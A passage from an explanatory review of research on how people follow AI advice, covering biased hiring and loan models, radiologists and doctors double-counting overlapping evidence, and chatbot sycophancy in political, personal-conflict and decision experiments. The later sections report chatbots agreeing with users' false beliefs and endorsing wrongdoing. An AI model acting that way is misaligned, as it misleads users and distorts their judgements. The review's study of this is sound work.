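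The table shows what the study can tell us about each explanation and what further data would help.

| Reason for rejecting a suggestion | Evidence from the study | What would test it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stereotype | Men accepted fewer majors that they saw as female-dominated | Describe the same major with different, but true, facts about its gender balance |
| Settled choice | Most students had one, but random assignment should have spread them evenly | Recruit students who have not chosen a major, and record the current major of those who have |
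| Poor fit | None, because accuracy was close to chance and measured on other people | Compare suggestions with separate tests of interests and ability, then follow students' grades and satisfaction |
| Unfamiliar major | None, because only the debiased version stopped favouring common majors | Add a version that stops favouring common majors but keeps the gender patterns |

In a follow-up survey, 20 of the students rated what would make them more likely to accept debiased recommendations. An explanation of the system's fairness scored highest, at 4.20 out of 5. The option of taking the subject as a minor came next, at 4.10; one student explained that they had already put three years into their major. Learning that the gender imbalance was smaller than they had assumed scored lowest, at 3.25. If these students predicted their own behaviour correctly, few of them had rejected a major because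 they overestimated its gender imbalance. But 20 volunteers is a very small sample, and people are often wrong about what would persuade them.

### Biased advice about other people

Students can reasonably choose a major based on their tastes, but an employer's preference for one race does not justify choosing one applicant over another. Experiments in which people judge others therefore avoid much of the ambiguity about whether a preference is a bias.

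In a hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues, 528 people screened résumés with simulated language models that favoured applicants of particular races. According to *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), participants followed the recommendations up to 90% of the time, even when the model was only moderately biased. *BiasLab* (2026), which seems to describe the same experiment, adds that people without AI advice chose applicants from different groups at equal rates.

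The participants showed no racial preference overall until they received advice from a biased model, so people may not need to share a model's bias to follow it. However, individual biases in opposite directions could have cancelled out, and people who already favoured a group may have been more likely to follow a model biased towards that group. A useful study would measure each person's choices without advice, then compare how they respond to models that share or oppose their bias.

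The 90% figure is a maximum and, going by these descriptions, it is not an uptake rate, because it isn't limited to opposing advice. It may also be a poor measure of individual mistakes. When two applicants are equally good, neither choice is a mistake, so a person might as well follow the model. The harm appears only over many decisions, when applicants from one group keep losing these ties. A manager who sees one pair of résumés at a time could easily miss this, just as the organiser of the all-male panel did.

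Whether a real model shares its user's racial bias may also depend on when the model was made. *BiasLab* cites earlier work in which language models favoured names associated with White people in 85% of cases. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared models on pairs of résumés that differed only in the applicant's name, and found that racial bias reversed direction between model generations. A manager whose old model shared their bias might therefore find that its replacement disagrees with them. The new model would not necessarily be a good correction, though, because its opposite bias would cause other mistakes.

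Two experiments on public-sector decisions tested whether people follow advice more when it fits a stereotype. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Neither experiment found that people deferred more to the algorithm than to the expert.

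The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This supports the thesis, but the effect did not differ significantly between algorithmic and human advice, so it isn't specific to models. The effect did not appear in a third experiment, with Dutch civil servants. That experiment took place soon after a scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits, which may have made officials more careful.

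*'Just like I thought'* reports a related experiment in which Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. Officers trusted and followed recommendations that fitted their professional judgement, and explanations had no effect on their trust. The trust finding is more informative, because here too "following" includes advice that people already agreed with. The experiment also concerns agreement rather than bias, since an officer's intuition may be prejudiced or may come from experience that the system lacks. The paper concludes both that officers' discretion could correct faulty recommendations and that it limits how far a fair system could correct officers' biases.

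Explanations made matters worse in an experiment on loans. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) trained a model to be biased against women. Some participants saw direct bias, where each loan applicant's profile listed their gender, while others saw indirect bias, where the profile listed the applicant's university, which was sometimes a women's college. In each set of ten profiles, the model predicted that two of the five women and three of the five men would repay on time.

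Some participants also saw how much each feature had contributed to the model's prediction. These explanations helped people notice the direct bias but not the indirect one. In both cases, the explanations made people more likely to go along with the model's biased predictions, so people can notice that a model is unfair and still follow it. Goyal and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people who noticed unfairness overrode the model more often, including when this made the decisions less fair.

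When the bias was indirect, participants who were told that the model was biased and which universities were associated with women became more aware of the unfairness. They also predicted more often that applicants from the disadvantaged group would repay. When the bias was direct, telling participants about it did not change how fair they thought the model was, probably because many had already noticed it. The experiment did not compare people who shared the model's bias with people who didn't, so it can't show whether the warning would work as well on someone who already thought that women were worse borrowers.

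## Specialists whose mistakes a model repeats

Most of the experiments so far used people with no training in the task. Specialists know more, but they may still miss a model's mistake if they work from the same scan as the model and misread it in the same way.

### Pathologists and tumour cells

Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, studied 28 people who work with tissue samples, 25 of them pathologists. The participants estimated what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because genetic tests on a tumour work only if the sample contains enough of its DNA. If a pathologist overestimates the percentage, the test may wrongly find nothing. Pathologists usually make the estimate by eye, and they often disagree.

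Participants judged 20 images alone. Two weeks later, they judged the same images again with a model's estimate beside each one. The estimates came from a real model, which was highly accurate on about half the images and made large errors on many of the others. In each round, participants had a ten-second countdown for half the images.

Rosbach and colleagues looked for false confirmation, using Rosenbacke's earlier definition. They selected images where the pathologist's first estimate, the model's estimate and the pathologist's final estimate all erred in the same direction, and the final estimate was off by more than 5 percentage points. For example, if 40% of the cells were tumour cells, a pathologist might first say 55%, see 60% from the model and settle on 58%.

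They then compared the model's distance from the person's first estimate with its distance from the final one. The coefficient was 0.61, so for every 10 points between the model and the first estimate, the final estimate was about 6 points from the model. As the paper defines the distances, the coefficient should be negative for anyone who moves part of the way to the model, so the researchers presumably reversed a sign. They interpreted the result as confirmation bias, because experts' final estimates were closest to the advice that was already closest to their own view.

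But someone who always moves 39% of the way towards the model's estimate, however far away it is, would produce the same coefficient, because 61% of the distance always remains. Rosbach and colleagues recognised this problem, so they also estimated how much weight participants gave to the model's estimate and to their own first estimate. When the model shared participants' error and was within 15 points of their first estimate, the weights were 0.60 for the model and 0.25 for their own estimate. When the model was further away, the weights were 0.43 for the model and 0.47 for their own estimate. Participants also felt more confident when the model was close (3.87 out of 5, compared with 3.24).

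This is better evidence, but I would still treat it with caution. When two numbers are close, it is hard to tell from a regression which one a person followed. On a simpler measure, the share of the distance that people moved, the gap was much smaller (0.55 against 0.49). Nobody made a second estimate without the model, so we don't know how much people would have changed their answers anyway after two weeks. The extra confidence may also come partly from the images, since people and models probably give similar estimates when an image is clear.

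Rosbach and colleagues expected time pressure to strengthen confirmation bias, but the coefficient fell from 0.65 without the countdown to 0.56 with it. People also relied more on the model under time pressure, moving 55% of the way towards it instead of 49%. The two results may reflect the same change, because people who move further towards the model end up closer to it, which lowers the coefficient. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that hurried experts follow the model whether or not it agrees with them.

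The study had only 28 participants, all from an existing professional network, so the sizes of these effects are very uncertain. The comparison of weights used 78 cases in which the model was close, fewer than three per person. The study also created time pressure with a countdown for each image, whereas the pressure in a real laboratory comes from the number of samples waiting.

Rosenbacke's own study, as Rosbach and colleagues describe it, gives a better idea of how much false confirmation might matter. Doctors assessed the risk of recurring ear infections with help from an AI. When the AI confirmed a wrong diagnosis, almost none changed their minds, and these cases made up two-thirds of all errors. The doctors had made these errors before they saw any advice, so the figure mostly measures missed corrections rather than new mistakes. In Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' experiment, false confirmations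 made up a similar estimated share of errors with the human-like aid.

### Psychologists, and radiologists who gave way

In triage, clinicians decide how urgently patients need care. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted and accepted an AI's triage recommendations more when the recommendations matched their own judgement. According to Rosbach and colleagues, the study measured acceptance by asking psychologists how likely they were to accept a recommendation, and those who rated their own expertise higher were more sceptical of recommendations that differed from their opinion.

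As with the Dutch police officers, higher acceptance of matching advice is little evidence of the AI's influence. The result on trust matters more, because if the AI gains a psychologist's trust by agreeing with them about one patient, that could affect how they treat its advice about the next. It is harder to judge whether self-described experts are right to be sceptical, because a real expert should doubt advice that contradicts them, but people can misjudge their own ability.

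Specialists sometimes follow advice that conflicts with their own view. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 40 mammograms, 12 of which came with a deliberately wrong suggestion from an AI. The wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Both groups over-relied on the AI even though they could rate most mammograms correctly, but the very experienced radiologists did so less.

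This is hard to reconcile with the idea that experts accept only what they already believe. The pathologists had settled on an answer before they saw the advice, which may matter. People who see the image and the suggestion together may never form an opinion of their own to defend.

### What an agreement is worth

Even specialists with no preference for agreement can draw the wrong conclusion from it because of correlation neglect, the failure to account for errors that sources share. A matching second opinion should reassure them less the more often the two sources are wrong together.

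In the 100-case example, the person is right 70% of the time and each model 80%. If a model's errors were independent of the person's, both would be right in 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of cases and both wrong in 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%. They would agree in 62 of the 100 cases and be right in 56 of those, or 90%. The table compares this hypothetical model with the two in the example.

| Out of 100 cases | Independent errors | Similar model | Complementary model |
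| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreements | 62 | 90 | 50 |
| Agreements that are right | 56 (90%) | 70 (78%) | 50 (100%) |
| Disagreements | 38 | 10 | 50 |
| Disagreements where the model is right | 24 (63%) | 10 (100%) | 30 (60%) |

People who assume a model's errors are independent of their own will feel 90% sure whenever it agrees with them. They should feel 78% sure when the similar model agrees, not much more than the 70% they started with, and certain when the complementary model agrees.

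We can also express this as odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The person starts with odds of 70 to 30, or 2.33. An independent model agrees with 80% of the person's right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, so its agreement multiplies these odds by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The similar model agrees with all of the right answers and two-thirds of the wrong ones, so its agreement should multiply the odds by only 1 / 0.67 = 1.5.

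The difference matters when a decision depends on how sure someone is. Suppose a doctor skips further tests whenever a diagnosis seems at least 85% likely. If the doctor uses the similar model and doesn't account for their shared mistakes, the doctor would skip the tests in all 90 cases where they agree, including the 20 where the diagnosis is wrong.

People who assume independence also misjudge disagreements. They would give either model a 63% chance of being right when it disagrees, which is nearly correct for the complementary model. But the similar model is right in all ten of its disagreements, so they would give those rare cases too little weight.

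The person in this example treats the two models identically, and that is enough to make them too confident when the similar model agrees.

### Radiologists who double-counted an X-ray

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026; working paper 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues looked for this error among 227 professional radiologists. The radiologists read chest X-rays of real patients, estimated the probability of various abnormalities and said whether each needed treatment or follow-up. The study's AI was CheXpert, an image classifier from 2019.

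The radiologists saw X-rays alone, with CheXpert's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. In one of three designs, 159 radiologists read each X-ray once. In another, 33 read every X-ray under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings. The remaining 35 read each X-ray first without the AI and then with it. The last two designs let the researchers see how the AI changed a radiologist's view of the same patient.

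Judged against the answers of five experienced chest radiologists, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the participating radiologists. The researchers estimated that the best possible combination of the AI's predictions and a radiologist's would have been more accurate than 86% of them. But seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' estimates closer to the AI's without improving their accuracy on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their average error by 4%.

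The average combines two opposite effects. The AI's predictions helped when they gave a very low probability of an abnormality and did harm when the probability was in the middle of the range. They also helped radiologists who had been unsure and harmed those who had been confident that nothing was there.

To explain this, the researchers estimated how radiologists combined the AI's evidence with their own:

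log(final odds) = b × log(AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds)

Here the AI's evidence is the factor by which its prediction should multiply the odds of an abnormality, like the 4 and the 1.5 above. An ideal reasoner would have b = d = 1. The estimates for radiologists were b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so they gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight.

Suppose a radiologist thinks an abnormality is 20% likely, or odds of 0.25, and the AI's evidence should multiply those odds by 8. The correct odds are then 2, or a probability of 67%. With the estimated weights, the odds come to 8^0.26 × 0.25^0.88 = 0.51, or a probability of 34%. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports that participants in a separate experiment also underweighted an AI's recommendations, which were in words instead of probabilities.

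But underweighting cannot explain why the AI's predictions sometimes made radiologists worse. Someone who adjusts too little in the right direction still gets closer to the right answer, so some radiologists must have adjusted in the wrong direction or too far.

A radiologist who ignores the overlap between their own reading of an X-ray and the AI's can raise their estimate of the chance of an abnormality when they should lower it. Suppose 10% of patients have the abnormality, and the AI predicts a 30% chance for one patient. Taken alone, the prediction is evidence for the abnormality. But if the radiologist has already noticed a shadow on the X-ray, and the AI usually predicts about 60% for such shadows when the abnormality is real, then 30% is low and counts against the abnormality.

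Agarwal and colleagues fitted three versions of the formula. One treated the AI's evidence as independent of anything the radiologist had seen, and the other two allowed for overlap. The first fitted the radiologists' behaviour far better, with a misfit score of 3, against 29 and 32 for the others.

They also found that neglecting the overlap would push a radiologist in the wrong direction in 22.5% of readings. In these, seeing the AI's prediction increased the average error by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another 25%, neglecting the overlap would move the radiologist in the right direction and not too far, and seeing the prediction reduced the error by 0.095. In the rest, where the radiologist might move too far, the error rose by 0.032. The gains and losses roughly cancel, which fits the finding of no average benefit.

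This is good but indirect evidence of correlation neglect. The researchers couldn't observe what a radiologist had noticed in an X-ray, so they inferred it from the radiologist's estimates without the AI. They did not register this part of the analysis in advance. The weight on the AI's evidence also depends on the version of the formula, and is 0.53 in the version that allows most fully for overlap. Results also varied among the radiologists, 48% of whom improved with the AI.

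Radiologists made the answer key, partly from the same X-rays, so any mistake that most radiologists make would count as a right answer. The experiment can show how people handle information they share with a model, but it cannot detect an error that the model shares with the whole profession.

### Family doctors who knew about the overlap

Radiologists might double-count the X-ray because nobody has told them how much their evidence overlaps with the AI's. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, tested this by telling doctors about the overlap. In late 2025, 372 Danish family doctors read descriptions of imaginary patients with symptoms of a urinary tract infection. They estimated the probability of a bacterial infection before and after seeing a test result.

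In the first stage, some doctors saw the result of a dipstick, the urine test they use every day, and the others saw the result of a hypothetical AI tool. The researchers gave both the same accuracy, with a positive result for 80% of patients with an infection and a negative result for 60% of those without. The doctors' estimates moved by 18.5 percentage points on average after a dipstick result, but by 41% less after the AI's. About a third of the doctors with the AI tool barely changed their estimates in most cases, compared with 7% of those with the dipstick.

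Doctors who ignored the AI tended to mention distrust or a lack of transparency, while those who used it were more likely to mention that it drew on more information than they had. This is some evidence against the thesis, because it suggests doctors value advice that tells them something new. It also fits Baines and colleagues' finding that people use advice more when an adviser has expertise they lack.

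In the second stage, all the doctors saw a dipstick result and an AI result, which always agreed. Half the doctors learned that the AI did not use the dipstick result, while the rest learned that it did and were reminded of this with every patient. For the second group, the dipstick result added little or no information, because the AI's result already reflected it.

For doctors who had seen the AI tool in the first stage, a positive AI result should have doubled the odds of infection (0.8 / 0.4 = 2). A separate positive dipstick result, which was less accurate in this stage, should have multiplied them by a further 1.4. A doctor who initially put the chance of infection at 50% should have raised it to 67% if the AI had already used the dipstick result, and to 74% if it had not.

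The doctors changed their estimates by almost the same amount whether or not the AI's result included the dipstick, and the data rule out a difference of more than about 3 points. Ideal reasoners with the same starting beliefs would have moved 7.3 points less, on average, when the dipstick was included. The mistake also affected treatment. Doctors prescribed antibiotics more often after a positive AI result with a redundant positive dipstick than after an equally informative AI result alone.

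This experiment provides the cleanest evidence that specialists neglect correlation, because the researchers randomly chose which doctors had overlapping information and told them about the overlap. It also suggests that simply telling doctors about an overlap will not solve the problem. But the patients were imaginary, and the overlap was in a single test result. A doctor might find it even harder to allow for a habit of thought they share with a model but have never noticed.

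In both medical experiments, specialists gave AI too little weight overall, but they did not give it less weight when its evidence repeated their own, or more when its evidence was new. A specialist can therefore give too little weight to a model that adds new evidence and still give too much to a similar model's agreement.

### New information and the penalty for misusing it

Two theoretical papers from 2026, by the same six researchers, work out when these habits make AI advice harmful. The earlier one, from February, is *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* by Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026). It divides the benefit of advice into two parts:

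benefit = value of the AI's new information − penalty for misusing it

The value of the new information is how much an ideal reasoner with the person's knowledge would gain from the AI. A very accurate model can therefore be worth little to someone who already has the same evidence. If the penalty is larger than this value, people do better without the advice.

In the 100-case example, the person who was unsure mostly when they were wrong raised their score from 70 to 91 by switching to the complementary model's answer only when unsure. The model's information was worth 21 correct answers. If they distrusted the model and switched in only half of those cases, they would gain 10.5 correct answers and miss the other 10.5. The similar model's information is worth only 10 correct answers.

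Amin and colleagues measure overlap as the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. They argue that this share doesn't have to fall as AI improves. Suppose 100 facts bear on a diagnosis and a doctor knows 30 of them. If a model has learned 50 of the facts at random, the doctor will already know about 15 of those, or 30%. If a better model has learned 80, the doctor will already know about 24, which is still 30%. But real models don't learn facts at random, so developers may be able to reduce the overlap through their choice of training data.

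They then consider a person who ignores the overlap completely. What happens as the AI improves depends on how much overlap there is:

- With low overlap, the AI's advice helps from the start, until the AI becomes so good that it does better alone.
- With moderate overlap, advice from a weak AI makes the person worse. A stronger AI helps, and a very strong one again does better alone.
- With high overlap, the person with advice is never the best option. The person should decide alone until the AI is good enough to take over.

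### Why distrust can help

The later paper, *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* by Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), separates two things about the user. One is how aware they are of the overlap, and the other is how much they trust the AI, meaning the weight they give its evidence compared with an ideal reasoner. Someone with no awareness of the overlap adds the two sets of evidence together:

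total evidence = own evidence + trust × AI's evidence

In an invented example, a doctor has ten equally informative clues about a diagnosis and is right 70% of the time. One model has five clues, four of which the doctor also has. Another has 30, three of which the doctor also has. The accuracy figures come from Kong and colleagues' formula.

| | Weak model, mostly shared clues | Strong model, mostly new clues |
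| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor alone | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| Model alone | 64.5% | 81.8% |
| Doctor who gives the model full weight | 69.8% | 83.6% |
| Doctor who gives the model a quarter weight | 70.3% | 78.6% |

A doctor who gives the weak model full weight counts four clues twice. A misleading clue does more damage when it counts twice, and the one new clue the model adds isn't enough to make up for that. If the doctor gives the model a quarter weight, the shared clues count only 1.25 times each and the new clue still helps a little. Trusting the model too little therefore partly offsets the error of not noticing the overlap.

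The same distrust does harm when the model is strong. Most of the strong model's clues are new to the doctor, so distrusting it prevents little double-counting and discards good evidence. A campaign to make doctors trust AI more would therefore help with the strong model and do slight harm with the weak one.

Double-counting lowers accuracy only slightly in this example, and the same would be true with other numbers. By the same formula, a person who is right 70% of the time and gives a model full weight can lose at most about 1 percentage point of accuracy by ignoring the overlap. But double-counting also makes people overconfident, like the doctor who skips further tests, and accuracy doesn't measure that.

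### When it is better to defer to the model

In the example with the strong model, a doctor who gives it a quarter weight is right 79% of the time, while the model alone is right 82% of the time, so the doctor would do better to accept its answer every time. The doctor still has something to add, since a doctor who gives the model full weight is right more often than the model alone. Under Kong and colleagues' assumptions, an ideal reasoner with both sets of evidence never does worse than the person or the model alone. Simply deferring to the model works better when the model is much more accurate than the person and the person would otherwise give it too little weight.

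Kong and colleagues find this pattern in ChatBench, a dataset in which 643 people answered multiple-choice questions with help from one of two 2024 chatbots, GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 21 percentage points, even though they gave the AI's information only 0.285 of the weight an ideal reasoner would. A strong model can help a lot even at a quarter of that weight, as it does in the table.

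GPT-4o alone did better than people who used it, while Llama-3.1-8b alone did about as well as people who used it. In a simulation where people gave each chatbot the right weight, accuracy rose by about 2.6 points with GPT-4o and hardly at all with Llama-3.1-8b.

The ChatBench analysis provides better evidence about trust than about correlation neglect. People and chatbots shared relatively little evidence on these questions, so the researchers could not estimate precisely how aware people were of the overlap. The researchers also assume that a chatbot's reply conveys all of its evidence. If someone asks a vague question and gets an incomplete answer, the analysis counts the missing information as distrust. Some of the apparent distrust may therefore come from poor communication, which more trust would not fix.

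The radiology experiment suggests that radiologists should defer to the AI in only some cases. When the AI gave a very low probability of an abnormality, its predictions improved the radiologists' estimates, but the AI alone was better still. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists did better than the AI, and better without its predictions than with them. Agarwal and colleagues used these results to work out whether the AI, a radiologist, or both should check each X-ray for one common abnormality, a cloudy area in the lung. If missing it is very costly, a radiologist should be involved in about half of the cases, and should not see the AI's prediction in most of those. If the radiologists were ideal reasoners and a missed abnormality cost $10,000, the AI would decide 21% of cases alone, and a person with access to its predictions would decide the rest.

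## Chatbots that agree with the user

The AI in the radiology experiment gives the same prediction for an X-ray whichever radiologist reads it. If it shares one radiologist's mistakes, it will contradict a colleague who makes different ones. A chatbot's answer depends partly on what the user has typed, so it can agree with both radiologists. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) gives the example of asking a chatbot whether films are getting longer or it's just you. The chatbot will probably agree that they are, and it will probably also agree if you ask whether they are getting shorter.

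This tendency to tell users what they already believe or want to hear is called sycophancy. It turns a chatbot into a similar model for each user, whatever that user's mistakes are. In the 100-case example, a chatbot that always agreed with the user would be right 70 times, like the user, and would confirm all 30 wrong answers. Because it would agree whether the user was right or wrong, its agreement should leave someone who is 70% sure at 70%, while agreement from an independent model would raise them to 90%.

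Researchers use "sycophancy" to describe several behaviors. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, list agreeing with a user's false claims, endorsing their actions in a personal conflict, supporting their political views and failing to question how they describe a situation. These behaviors don't always occur together, since a chatbot can contradict a user and still take their side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, give the example of a user who admits doing something wrong and is told that they did what was right for them.

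Giving way to the user isn't always a mistake. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) describes a test of three chatbots on mathematical and medical questions, in which 58% of the interactions were sycophantic. But according to Batista and Griffiths, the chatbots changed a right answer to a wrong one in only about 15% of cases. In most of the others, the user's objection was presumably correct.

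### Why training on ratings rewards agreement

Developers train chatbots partly on human ratings. Typically, people compare two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer, and the developer adjusts the chatbot to produce more answers like it. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, cite work by Sharma and colleagues as evidence that raters can favour answers that agree with the user, even when those answers are no more truthful.

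This can happen even if raters dislike flattery. Suppose the person in the 100-case example rates answers to their own questions and picks whichever answer they think is right. They will pick the right one 70 times and the wrong one 30 times, so a model trained only to please them would learn all 30 mistakes. Another rater would reward different mistakes, so if people's questions reveal what they believe, a chatbot can get the best ratings by adapting to each person. Asking raters to be more conscientious won't fix this unless they also have a way to check the answers.

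Naveed and Fain tested GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, for sycophancy. On one set of opinion questions, it agreed with the user's stated view 72% of the time by default and 55% of the time when instructed to put accuracy before agreement. On factual questions, where a simulated user kept pushing for a different answer, it was right 60% of the time by default, 82% with the accuracy instruction and 9% with an instruction to agree as much as possible. Developers can therefore change how sycophantic a chatbot is just by changing its instructions.

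Chatbots can also adopt a user's way of describing an issue without endorsing any particular claim. *AI Pandering*, an audit of ChatGPT and Grok, documents this for political questions.

### Arguing about gun control

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied how such agreement affects political attitudes in three experiments with 3,285 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and how certain they were, had a short conversation with GPT-4o, and then rated both again. One group used the chatbot without added instructions, another used a version instructed to validate the participant's view, and a third used a version instructed to question it. A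 control group talked to the chatbot about owning cats and dogs.

The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and extended the test to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third, with 1,183 people, used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, and tested the facts a chatbot offered separately from its validation of the user.

According to Iyer, the agreeing chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4.04 points. The disagreeing chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than the control group's. GPT-4o without special instructions did not make attitudes significantly more extreme, which the researchers had not expected. The study is therefore much weaker evidence about ordinary chatbots than about deliberately sycophantic ones.

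People also preferred the agreeing chatbots and chose them more often. They saw these chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased, although both had instructions on how to respond to the participant's view. To someone who is sure that gun control saves lives, a chatbot that agrees seems to be stating facts. This is much like the bias blind spot, except that people missed the bias in a chatbot because it matched their own opinion.

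The disagreeing chatbots moderated people's views by nearly as much as the agreeing ones hardened them, which would be unlikely if people simply discounted advice they thought was biased. GPT-5 likewise persuaded most of the people who disagreed with it in Jones and colleagues' experiment. The bigger obstacle to correcting people's views may be that people won't talk to a chatbot that challenges them when they have a choice.

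These chatbots based their position on the participant's, but a chatbot with fixed political views would agree with some users and oppose others. If the same figures applied, a chatbot that favoured gun control would make supporters of gun control about 2.7 points more favourable to it and opponents about 2.3 points less hostile. Both groups would move towards the chatbot's view, but only the opponents would be likely to call the chatbot biased. This is a guess from averages, and a shift of 2 points wouldn't make many people change sides.

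Views on gun control depend partly on values, so these shifts aren't necessarily over-reliance. The agreeing chatbots also increased people's tendency to rate themselves as better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy, which is the clearest sign of a mistake.

*Confirmation Bias in Human-AI Interactions* (Hinduja, Ebel and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment presented at ICIS, an information systems conference. It measured whether people favoured information that fitted their beliefs, both for single snippets of information and for their beliefs as a whole. Confirmation bias persisted at the level of beliefs. Neither using AI nor getting guidance on how to prompt it made a significant difference, even though the AI was better than groups of people at identifying credible information. These results are preliminary and can't rule out a modest effect in either direction.

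### Hearing that you were in the right

In a study of personal conflicts, Cheng and colleagues tested 11 leading models and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The tests included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases.

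They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four such conflicts and read a reply that either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like, and the second varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns.

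The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after affirmation than after disapproval, in points on seven-point scales.

| | Imagined conflict, style varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source varied (801) | Real conflict, live chat (800) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
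| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Willingness to use it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

All these differences were significant. In an exploratory analysis of letters that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, Cheng and colleagues also found that 75% of those who had met with disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of the others.

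Participants often described the sycophantic chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and those who saw the adviser as more objective were more strongly affected by its affirmation. Participants rated the same reply as worse and less trustworthy when they thought an AI, rather than a person, had written it, yet its affirmation influenced them just as much. A label warning that advice comes from an AI would therefore probably do little to reduce this influence.

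The imagined conflicts come closest to showing over-reliance, because the forum's users had already judged the person to be in the wrong, though they could have their own biases. In the live chats, nobody knew who was right, so some people who apologised after the chatbot disapproved may have had nothing to apologise for.

The experiments also compared affirmation only with disapproval, so they can't show whether a sycophantic chatbot leaves people worse off than no chatbot at all. Cheng and colleagues considered using a neutral reply, but found that people often took it as approval. Ibrahim and colleagues included a neutral chatbot, which presented several perspectives without taking a side. Their five studies had 3,075 participants, and one lasted three weeks. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that sycophantic AI makes dealing with other people feel more effortful and less satisfying over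 time. If so, people may also lose friends who would have told them they were wrong.

### Agreeable advice that moved people away from their first view

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), which included a group with no chatbot, provides the strongest evidence that ordinary sycophancy does less harm than people fear. In March 2026, 1,510 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to send to a stranger, how to invest savings or what someone's tax bill would be. They first said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or talked for about three minutes with a chatbot based on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. By default, their opening message told the chatbot their initial leaning.

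The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. A second version, with an added instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons, averaged 77%.

Without a chatbot, the final choices of people who leaned one way and people who leaned the other differed by 1.03 standard deviations. The ordinary chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth, while the more sycophantic one left it almost unchanged (a drop of 0.03, not significant). If agreement hardened people's views, the gap should have widened. When Conlon and Schwardmann used people's certainty instead of their choices for three yes-or-no decisions, the ordinary chatbot's effect was smaller, at 0.13, but still clear.

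In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. Few people had expected this pattern. Of 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people further apart.

The more sycophantic chatbot moved people less, so sycophancy did matter, but useful information seems to have outweighed it. Suppose a chatbot raises five considerations for your leaning and three against, close to the average of 62% in favor. You had probably already thought of most of the reasons for your leaning. If you knew four of the five but none of the three, the chatbot has given you one new reason to go ahead and three new reasons not to.

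This requires people to notice which reasons are new to them. The doctors and radiologists in earlier experiments failed to do that with test results and probabilities. I suspect it is easier with arguments, because you can recognise a reason you have already thought of, but you can't tell from a probability what it is based on. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

This result has limits. Most of the decisions were unfamiliar, and participants had thought about them for only a minute or two, so they had little at stake in their first leaning. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm where someone's identity or self-image is involved, as in politics and personal conflicts. The conversations were also short, and the chatbots' replies were usually about two sentences long.

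### True examples that mislead

A chatbot can mislead people without saying anything false. Batista and Griffiths show how with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. People see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and have to work out the rule behind them. The rule here is that all three numbers are even, but many people guess something narrower, such as even numbers that go up by 2.

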